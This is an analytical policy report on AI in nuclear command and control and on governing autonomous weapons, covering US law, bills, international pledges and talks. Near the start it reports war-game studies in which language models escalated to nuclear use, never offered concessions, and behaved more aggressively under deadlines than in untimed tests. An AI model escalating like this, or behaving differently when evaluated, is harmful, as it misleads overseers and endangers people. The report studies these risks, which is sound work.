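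At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. A model deliberately chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice, both times after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower but still extreme action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

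Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior greatly. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all of its open-ended games against the other models and won 75% of its games with a deadline. A safety test without time pressure might have made it look much more restrained than it would be in a real crisis.

These percentages are not forecasts. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and the rules rewarded victory. Some prompts told a leader that an opportunity might not come again, so the models' risk-taking is unsurprising. The study included only 21 games, and those with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to isolate. No humans played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a separate study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly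 more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne also writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results are more relevant to the third step of the chain, where a model might draft options for a tired president. A model that never suggests a concession would give poor advice, even if a human always made the final decision.

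### The case for AI in warning and communications

The existing NC3 system is unsafe, as Thule and the 1983 alarm show, although opponents of AI in NC3 sometimes write as if it were safe. Technical failures caused several other false alarms. Agahi thinks AI could help operators recognise a faulty sensor and concentrate on credible threats. Schwartz and Horowitz list further benefits that other scholars have proposed, such as finding weak points in a country's own command system and using satellite images to check whether states are obeying arms control agreements.

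These uses could also reduce the fear of losing the ability to retaliate. A president who trusts that communications will survive an attack has less reason to launch on a warning. There is therefore a good case for using AI in warning systems, provided that the AI reduces false alarms and officers keep a separate way to check its output.

### The case for automated retaliation

A more radical proposal would automate the response itself. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union deployed during the Cold War, is a partial precedent. Once someone had switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to monitor Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and could not communicate with the Soviet leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

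Perimeter was only semi-automated, since a person in the bunker made the final decision. It responded to explosions, not to warnings of approaching missiles, so the moon could not have triggered it. It may have made Soviet leaders more willing to wait during an alarm, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need something similar, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz). They reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy America's leaders and communications before anyone could order retaliation. In their view, an automatic response would remove that reason to attack.

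This is a serious argument about deterrence, and it answers a real problem. The objections to it are stronger:

- A system that acts on warnings would face the base-rate problem described above. A system that waits for explosions, like Perimeter, would largely avoid it, but it could still misread a single accidental or terrorist explosion during a failure of communications.
- Engineers could never test it under real conditions, because nobody has data from a nuclear war.
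- Hackers might trigger it or disable it. Disconnecting it from the internet would not be enough, as the United States and Israel showed when they sabotaged an Iranian nuclear site with the Stuxnet computer worm.
- America's submarines already make it very hard to prevent retaliation. Improving the communications that reach them would address much of the same problem without removing anyone's judgement.

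Schwartz and Horowitz also worry that an aggressor could use automation to make threats. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer may be more convincing, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

Three survey experiments in the United Kingdom tested this, first on 800 citizens, then on about 1,060 more, and finally on 117 members of parliament (MPs). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, the threat was vague. In a second, Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike but kept control of the decision. In a third, he announced that AI would automatically launch a nuclear strike if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

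In the first experiment, citizens put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. The share who strongly opposed crossing his red line was also higher, at 20% when the threat was automated compared with 10.9% when he kept control. The second experiment used milder wording and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Citizens still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

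The MPs saw almost no difference in the chance of a nuclear strike, putting it at 39.1% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the ordinary one. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

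*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) later summarised the study as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Among the MPs, who are closest to the people who would decide, automated threats increased willingness to back down but were not more credible. The scenario also strengthened the threat by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this to its enemies.

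The experiments therefore show at most a modest temptation to automate. But an automated threat is supposed to work because nobody can easily stop the machine, so the machine would also be hard to stop if it mistook the moon for an attack.

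## What do the rules on AI in nuclear command require?

Most rules on AI in nuclear command concern the moment of launch, and few are law. The United States has a statutory policy and several bills. Other nuclear-armed states have made pledges, and states without nuclear weapons have called for more. The texts differ most in how many steps before a launch they cover.

### The American law: section 1638

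Congress enacted section 1638 in December 2024 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the American armed forces. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, US policy is that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards are the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons.

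"Positive human actions" presumably means that somebody has to do something, such as turn a key, before an order takes effect, and that a computer could not proceed just because nobody objected. The requirement protects the last steps of the chain, when crews receive an order and carry it out. The section assumes that the president makes the decision, and it sets no conditions on the information he receives beforehand.

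The policy is also weak as law. It uses "should not" where a prohibition would use "may not". No official has the job of enforcing it, and it requires no tests or reports and sets no penalties. Members of Congress can cite it when they question the Pentagon, but it would be hard to take anyone to court for ignoring it.

The section opens with a fairly favourable view of AI in a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force. Congress thought AI could improve the security of strategic communications and early warning networks, help planners reduce collateral damage, and model how ageing weapons would function. It added that particular care was needed to keep AI from making these systems easier to compromise.

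Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while keeping final authorisation "firmly under human control". This slightly overstates the provision on both points. Congress praised AI for making warning networks more secure, but the section neither permits nor forbids using AI to judge whether a warning is real. The text implies that a human gives final authorisation but contains no separate rule requiring it.

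Gaps of this kind matter more now than they did in 2024. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that companies selling AI to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of their models. A supplier therefore can't refuse a nuclear use that is lawful only because Congress hasn't prohibited it.

### Three bills that would forbid more

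Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate), and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck sought the same prohibition in the House. The Senate bill would have barred federal funding for using an autonomous weapons system "that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for one. It defined such control as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use".

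That definition is demanding, because an officer who simply approved a target chosen by software would arguably not control its selection. But the bill applied this test only to autonomous weapons systems, as a Pentagon directive defines them. That excludes warning software and programs that draft a target list for a general to sign. Even the Soviet Perimeter system might have fallen outside the ban, because a person in a bunker made its final decision. The bill would have banned fully automatic retaliation, which few people want, but it would not have restricted decision support.

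The bill used the directive's definition as it stood on the date of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban later by rewriting the directive. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. By then the bill was dead, and AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists it as defunct.

Its main idea returned that same month in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang describes the ban as categorical. The Senate text was still a committee draft, and the less detailed House version left more to the Pentagon.

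The committee largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate). Their bill would bar the Secretary of Defense from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon" unless another statute allows it. The exception would change little, since Congress can always override one of its laws with another.

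The words "for the decision" are a bigger problem. They could mean only that AI may not make the decision, or also that it may not help a person make it, which would rule out software that recommends a launch or ranks the president's options. The narrower reading is more likely, because Coons and Reed would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI as far as practicable. An added sentence on decision support would make the meaning clear.

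Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate), goes further in one respect. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or for "the execution of launching or detonating" one. This ban does not mention the decision to launch, which is where the committee's draft is firmest. The bill addresses that decision separately and less firmly, through a policy that AI may not "substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions about the use of force.

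Targeting deserves its own rule because planners choose most nuclear targets long before a crisis, and a president with ten minutes to decide will probably pick from the options they prepared. In a July 2026 speech, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Daryl Kimball warned that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as of the decision itself.

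A reasonable objection to Gillibrand's ban is that it might prohibit useful planning software. Section 1638 supports AI in planning because it might reduce collateral damage, and a program that works out which of two aim points would kill fewer people seems worth having. Gillibrand's bill does not define selection, so it is unclear whether such a program "selects" a target. Gillibrand could keep the benefit by allowing AI to estimate the effects of a strike while requiring a planner to choose the target and record the reasons.

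The bill also contradicts itself. It lists AI for nuclear target selection and launch among the "high-consequence" applications that a senior official may approve after testing, but a later section bans the same uses outright. Pentagon lawyers would probably have to treat the ban as decisive, because otherwise it would have no effect, but it would be better to resolve the conflict in the bill itself.

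### What nuclear-armed states have pledged

As written, American policy was broader than any of these bills. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Markey's bill quotes, committed the United States to human involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that commitment to the sensors, the analysts and the briefing.

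The United Kingdom and France joined the United States in making a similar pledge in a 2022 paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Britain's defence AI strategy that year also promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems. In February 2023, the US State Department tried to establish a wider norm with the first version of its declaration on military AI, which urged states to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear weapons.

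None of these governments defined "critical". The term might cover a program that removes noise from a radar signal, or only the final assessment that an attack is under way. A government can therefore automate a good deal and still believe that it has kept its promise. A new administration can also drop a pledge made in an earlier posture review when it writes its own.

China was not part of the 2022 pledge. In November 2024, however, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and created no treaty obligation. It was also narrower than the 2022 pledge, because it covered only the decision and not the information a leader would base it on.

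Russia took part in neither the three-country pledge nor the Lima statement, so they don't cover one of the two biggest nuclear arsenals. Russia's absence isn't evidence that it plans to automate a launch, but the human role in Perimeter doesn't commit Russia to keeping one in its next system.

### What the wider world has asked for

In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, despite opposition from some states. Such resolutions express the view of the states that vote for them, but they do not bind any state.

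The NPT offered a more promising forum, since the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to it. But its 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026), so there was no agreed outcome that could include a pledge on AI. The nuclear powers also split in a later UN vote on a Japanese-led resolution for nuclear disarmament in general. Russia and China voted against it, while the United States and France abstained (Jiji Press, 2026).

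In December 2026, 75 states at the review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons urged every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons fully under human control. According to ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), they also warned about the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command and control systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries attended.

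### A human decision based on a machine's information

The table below sorts the main texts by the steps they cover. "Human role" means the text calls for human control or involvement without banning AI.

| Text | Status | Warning and assessment | Options and targets | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Law, as a statement of policy | Urges care | No specific limit | Assumes the president decides | Human role |
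| Markey's 2023 bill | Defunct bill | No limit | Bans autonomous weapons without human control | Same ban | Same ban |
| Senate committee's FY2027 text | Draft bill | No specific limit | No specific limit | Bans AI | No specific limit |
| Gillibrand's 2026 bill | Bill | No ban | Bans AI from selecting targets | Human role | Bans AI |
| US, British and French pledge of 2022 | Pledge | Human role in critical actions | Human role in critical actions | Human role | Human role in critical actions |
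| US–China statement of 2024 | Pledge | No limit | No limit | Human role | No limit |

The columns on the left cover most of the danger described in the previous section and have the weakest rules. Suppose software wrongly classifies a signal as an incoming missile, another program drafts three responses, and the president picks one with six minutes left. The president has made the decision and the officers who turned the keys have taken positive human action, so nobody has broken section 1638, the Lima statement or, on its narrow reading, the Senate committee's draft. The 2022 pledge might be broken, but only if the governments concerned agreed that the software's role was critical and that no human had been properly involved in it.

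A rule about who decides can easily preserve formal authority, but its central weakness is that the people or software that produced the warning and the list of options may already have made the real choice. Automation bias makes this worse, because an officer may pass on the software's conclusion without really checking it.

It is hard to tell how close the United States is to this situation. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". That sounds different from the view of outside researchers that AI plays a secondary role in nuclear operations. Both may be true if most of the command's AI does routine analysis, but the commander's phrase about interpreting "vast data streams" could cover anything from maintenance records to missile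 warnings.

There is still a good case for banning AI only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is the only step on which almost everyone agrees, including the United States and China. A ban on AI in warning systems would also rule out software that might reduce false alarms. The earlier steps therefore need conditions on how AI is used, and drafting those conditions is the difficult part.

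### Turning human control into procedures

*AI and Nuclear Command*, a November 2026 article in *Arms Control Today*, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

**Independent confirmation.** A government could forbid officers to report an attack to the president as confirmed unless two kinds of sensor had detected it separately. The wording would have to cover software as well as sensors. In the invented example from the previous section, false alarms came once in ten years, and radar wrongly confirmed one in a hundred of them, so a confirmed false alarm came once in a thousand years. Now suppose that one false alarm in ten comes from a flaw in software that both channels share, and that this flaw always fools both:

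confirmed false alarms per year = 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011

That is one about every 90 years. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls from about half to about 8%. A rule that required two sensors but let one program interpret both could therefore lose most of the protection the second sensor was meant to add.

A rule might require a minimum number of minutes between an assessed warning and any launch order, which would prevent leaders from using AI to act faster. But a president may have only ten minutes to decide, so a fifteen-minute minimum would amount to a ban on launching before impact. Some people would welcome that, since submarines could still retaliate. A government that fears losing its command system probably would not accept it, and a president could waive the rule in the kind of crisis it was written for. A more modest rule would leave the deadline unchanged and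 require leaders to use any minutes saved by software for consultation or further checks.

Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to test a high-consequence application under realistic conditions before deploying it, including against an adversary's interference where feasible. An official at the level of an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve the deployment in writing. The Pentagon would also need fallback procedures, records of what the system did, and continuous monitoring. These duties may not cover warning software, because the bill's definition of a high-consequence application mentions any use relating to nuclear command, but the list of uses that the Secretary must designate mentions only nuclear targeting and launch.

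A useful test would measure a quantity that software tests alone can't reveal:

false alarms believed per year = false alarms per year × share that officers believe

Exercises with planted false alarms could estimate the share, though officers who know they are in an exercise may be calmer or more suspicious than they would be in a real crisis. A rise in the share could cancel the benefit of a more accurate system, as in the previous section's example.

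Gillibrand would require an identified human decision-maker who is trained in how the system fails and has the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override it. This is better than simply requiring a human in the loop. That person would also get the information needed to understand important outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". Even the developers of a large neural network can't fully explain how it works, so this qualification might excuse not providing much of that information.

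**Notification of failures.** Under the same bill, a company that supplies frontier models to the Pentagon would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, such as deception. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. Reports on this schedule would come far too late to help during an alarm, but they could stop the same fault from causing another.

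Rival governments could also agree to notify each other when AI in their warning systems fails. This could build on a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each agreed to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. But a government may not want to tell an enemy that its warning system has failed.

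### Why outsiders can hardly check, and why pledges still matter

Arms control has usually concerned objects that inspectors can count. Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, inspectors could visit bases and compare what they found with each side's declarations. That treaty expired in 2026. Software inside NC3 would be much harder to verify even if relations were good:

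- A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but the computers in a command bunker look the same whether or not they run AI.
- Inspectors who examined the code could learn how to hack it or deceive it. A state would be giving its enemy a way to attack its ability to retaliate, which is the fear that makes governments want automation in the first place.
- A state could install different software an hour after the inspectors had left.
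- The presence of a person proves little. An observer could watch an officer approve a warning and still not know whether the officer had any real freedom to reject it.

States could exchange descriptions of their procedures or invite observers to an exercise. This would help honest governments understand each other, but a dishonest one could fake the exercise.

Pledges of human control may well be worthless against secret systems. The Soviet Union did not advertise Perimeter, and no pledge would have exposed it. But a pledge can discourage, though not prevent, automation meant to frighten an enemy, because the threat works only if the enemy knows about it. A government that had promised human control would therefore have to break its promise in public.

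Pledges also affect people inside the government that makes them. An officer or engineer who is told to remove a human check can point to the promise, and a legislator can ask how the government is keeping it. Verification is much easier within a government, because members of the congressional armed services committees can receive classified briefings that Russian and Chinese inspectors cannot. Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to notify those committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI, with a summary of the tests and the names of the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could wait until 48 hours after deployment.

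## How are autonomous weapons governed?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, and the main international rules are the general laws of war. Governments spent much of 2026 trying to rewrite or add to both. By December they had issued an order to revise the directive and agreed to continue talks, but a defence bill was still unfinished.

### How autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe

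The usual objections to autonomous weapons are humanitarian. A machine might mistake a civilian for a soldier, nobody might be held responsible for the mistake, and many people think a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if it made no mistakes. These objections apply even when a weapon kills only one person.

The catastrophic objection is about scale. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and several campaign groups made both objections. They raised concerns about civilians and accountability, and warned that autonomous weapons make conflicts more likely to escalate, according to Newstes's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021), a Russian-language summary of a Reuters report.

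Escalation could be very quick if opposing weapons react to each other. Suppose that two navies patrol the same strait with autonomous boats that return fire, and one boat fires by mistake. If each shot provokes an average of r shots from the other side, the expected total after n rounds of return fire is:

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ

The exchange dies out after about five shots when r = 0.8 but keeps growing when r = 1.2, reaching a total of about 225 shots after 20 rounds. If each round takes five seconds, 20 rounds take 100 seconds, which is probably less time than an officer would need to find out who fired first.

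These numbers are invented, and real boats would run out of ammunition. Human crews can escalate too, but they are slower and sometimes hold their fire, which lowers r. Neither navy could work out r beforehand, because it depends partly on the other side's secret software.

A battle between uncrewed boats might kill nobody, so the danger depends on how leaders respond. They may even tolerate losing a machine more easily than losing a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people over an unmanned aircraft.

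A large force running the same software could also fail all at once. Suppose an army sends out 10,000 drones, each with a 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If the drones fail independently, about ten will do so on each mission, and the army will almost never see more than 25. If they can only fail together, for instance because of a flawed update, all 10,000 will attack the wrong targets on about one mission in 1,000, and none will on the others. The average is ten failures per mission in both cases, so a test that measured only the average would not distinguish them.

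Autonomous weapons could make mass killing cheap. A leader who wants to massacre civilians has usually needed many people willing to do it, and some of them might refuse. At $1,000 each, 10,000 autonomous drones would cost $10 million, and if one in ten killed somebody, 1,000 people would die. The buyer would still have to obtain explosives and launch the drones without being stopped. The toll would be far below a nuclear war's, but well above the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

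None of these catastrophes has happened. A UN report in March 2021 described what was apparently the first attack by autonomous drones, in Libya. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, November 2026) say that militaries have used such drones in a few conflicts but not yet widely. The argument that these weapons could cause a catastrophe therefore depends on reasoning about much larger forces than anyone has used so far.

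The two objections also support different rules. A ban on weapons that target people would answer much of the humanitarian objection, but it would not stop two navies' autonomous boats from shooting at each other. A limit on the number of drones one army could launch together would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it would still allow a single drone to select and kill a person without human approval. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help with both problems, but it would slow responses. Ships already use automatic guns to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot.

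### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in November 2012. The policy's stated aim, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, was to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. It listed coding errors, broken communications and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of such failures.

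In January 2023, the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. An official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing each target, or by allowing a drone to attack any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour. The vagueness has an advantage, since a gun that intercepts missiles and a drone that attacks people probably need different amounts of human involvement. But it also leaves the Pentagon to judge its own compliance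 with a standard it can reinterpret.

The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. Among other things, they check that the weapon has been tested realistically against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't complete an attack within its commander's limits.

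Operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks are exempt from this review, as are semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is hard to apply. If an operator gives a drone a picture of one type of rocket launcher and the drone finds three, it is unclear whether the operator or the drone selected those three. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update but not a complete rewrite.

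Reviews also require staff, and the Pentagon is short of people who know its AI policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO questioned ten officials, each from one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten positions.

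The survey casts doubt on whether the Pentagon would notice if a fielded weapon began to behave differently, though ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage. It doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because the principles come from a separate 2021 memo.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. The update had to be consistent with both a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and a demand for AI that is reliable, controllable and rigorously tested by the military.

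These aims are compatible if the barriers really are unnecessary, but the memorandum doesn't identify the barriers. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which an operator could arguably do by stopping a drone after its first mistaken attack. Trump mentions human oversight only to criticise foreign competitors for neglecting it, and doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. The timetable is also odd, because standard methods for testing national security AI were due a month after the new directive.

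Reactions to the call for updated policies differed. Rocco welcomed it in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought it could "herald a major change in autonomous warfighting policy" (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Pentagon against any revision that shortened testing, reduced safeguards or limited commanders' use of their own judgment (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). He also asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). This is a good question because an enemy who learns to deceive one drone may be able to deceive every drone with the same software, causing correlated failures.

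The 90 days ended on September 3, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. It may have finished one without announcing it, and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so the committees may learn of a revision before the public does.

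In April, the Pentagon revised a related policy, its targeting doctrine, without disclosing the change, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements could both be accurate, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is partly about the future.

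### The Senate committee's framework

An administration can rewrite a directive whenever it likes, but it needs Congress to change a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee therefore proposed to put much of Directive 3000.09 into law through its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The committee largely supports autonomous weapons, and its text also contains the ban on AI nuclear launch decisions. According to Liang, it would require the following:

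- Human operators must be able to supervise a weapon, and must receive enough data to monitor it.
- Operators must have a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must follow specified criteria for testing, and its operational test office must check that weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".
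- A repository must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The framework would also write the directive's review process into law. This would make the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" more definite, since the Pentagon could no longer claim that a weapon nobody could supervise or stop met it.

The strength of such duties depends on their wording. A similar Senate bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, requires its safeguards only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision and means of intervention only "when appropriate given system design". If the final law kept those words, designers could build a weapon too fast to supervise and then argue that supervision was inappropriate for it. Congress could prevent this by requiring a senior official to justify each exception in writing.

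Supervision would do little to stop two navies' boats from escalating within 100 seconds, especially if one officer were watching 50 boats. Limiting how many times a boat may return fire before asking permission would help more. In the earlier example, a pause after five rounds would keep the expected total to about ten shots if both navies had the same rule.

Manual control can also fail if an enemy jams a drone's radio, so designers must decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact with its operator will return home, land or continue its attack. Returning is safer for civilians, but it would let the enemy stop attacks by jamming, which is one reason militaries want autonomy.

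The incident repository is probably the most useful part of the framework against correlated failure. If one drone attacks the wrong vehicle because of a software flaw, a prompt report could lead commanders to ground the others. Aviation authorities already ground aircraft in this way. For the repository to work, someone would need the power to ground a whole fleet, even during a war.

Testing would help too, but the administration's budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds. The office also could not test American weapons against the actual software in enemy weapons. The framework does not address cheap, mass use of autonomous weapons by terrorists or foreign armies, who would not be following American law.

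### The House text and the state of the bill

The House's AI provisions are more limited. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, along with a framework for deploying AI models faster (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The full House narrowly passed the bill on July 22 with the incident program still in it (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

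The House program is broader than the Senate's repository in one respect, because it covers all the department's AI and not only weapons and related systems. But reporting incidents does not oblige anyone to prevent them. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as generally favourable to industry and innovation, and the Senate as sometimes more rigid.

The Senate has not debated its bill. A motion to begin debate failed on July 14 with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, ten short of the number needed. Democrats opposed it because of Trump's military actions against Iran and the size of the budget, so the vote is little evidence of senators' views on autonomous weapons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in November. The bill was still unfinished at the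 start of December.

If Congress doesn't enact it by January 3, 2027, both versions expire. That would delay the Senate framework but might not end it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill the framework is based on, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

The Pentagon is preparing to use autonomous weapons in larger numbers. On December 3 it published milestones for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not support it. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. A single command could make shared flaws easier to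 find and fix, but it could also spread them by encouraging every service to buy the same software.

### The laws of war and voluntary declarations

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether any new weapon would be lawful to use. The United States has not joined that protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

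These reviews address the humanitarian objection to autonomous weapons better than the catastrophic one. A lawyer can ask whether an autonomous boat distinguishes warships from ferries, but the review doesn't normally cover what happens when 50 such boats meet 50 of the enemy's. Every shot in the resulting battle might be lawful. States also conduct their own reviews and rarely publish them.

The United States launched the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states promise legal reviews, training, testing and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The final November text omits the sentence on nuclear weapons that was in the February version. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, so it doesn't cover the most likely opponents in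 a fast exchange between large autonomous forces.

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has included China, but it has lost support among the major military powers as the weapons have become more capable. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and both the United States and China declined.

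### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

In 2018 only 26 of 88 participants in UN talks supported a full ban on autonomous weapons, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). Russia argued that existing international law was enough. It was prepared to accept a French and German proposal for a political statement about the key role of humans, but that also failed. In 2019 states agreed on guiding principles under which humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons.

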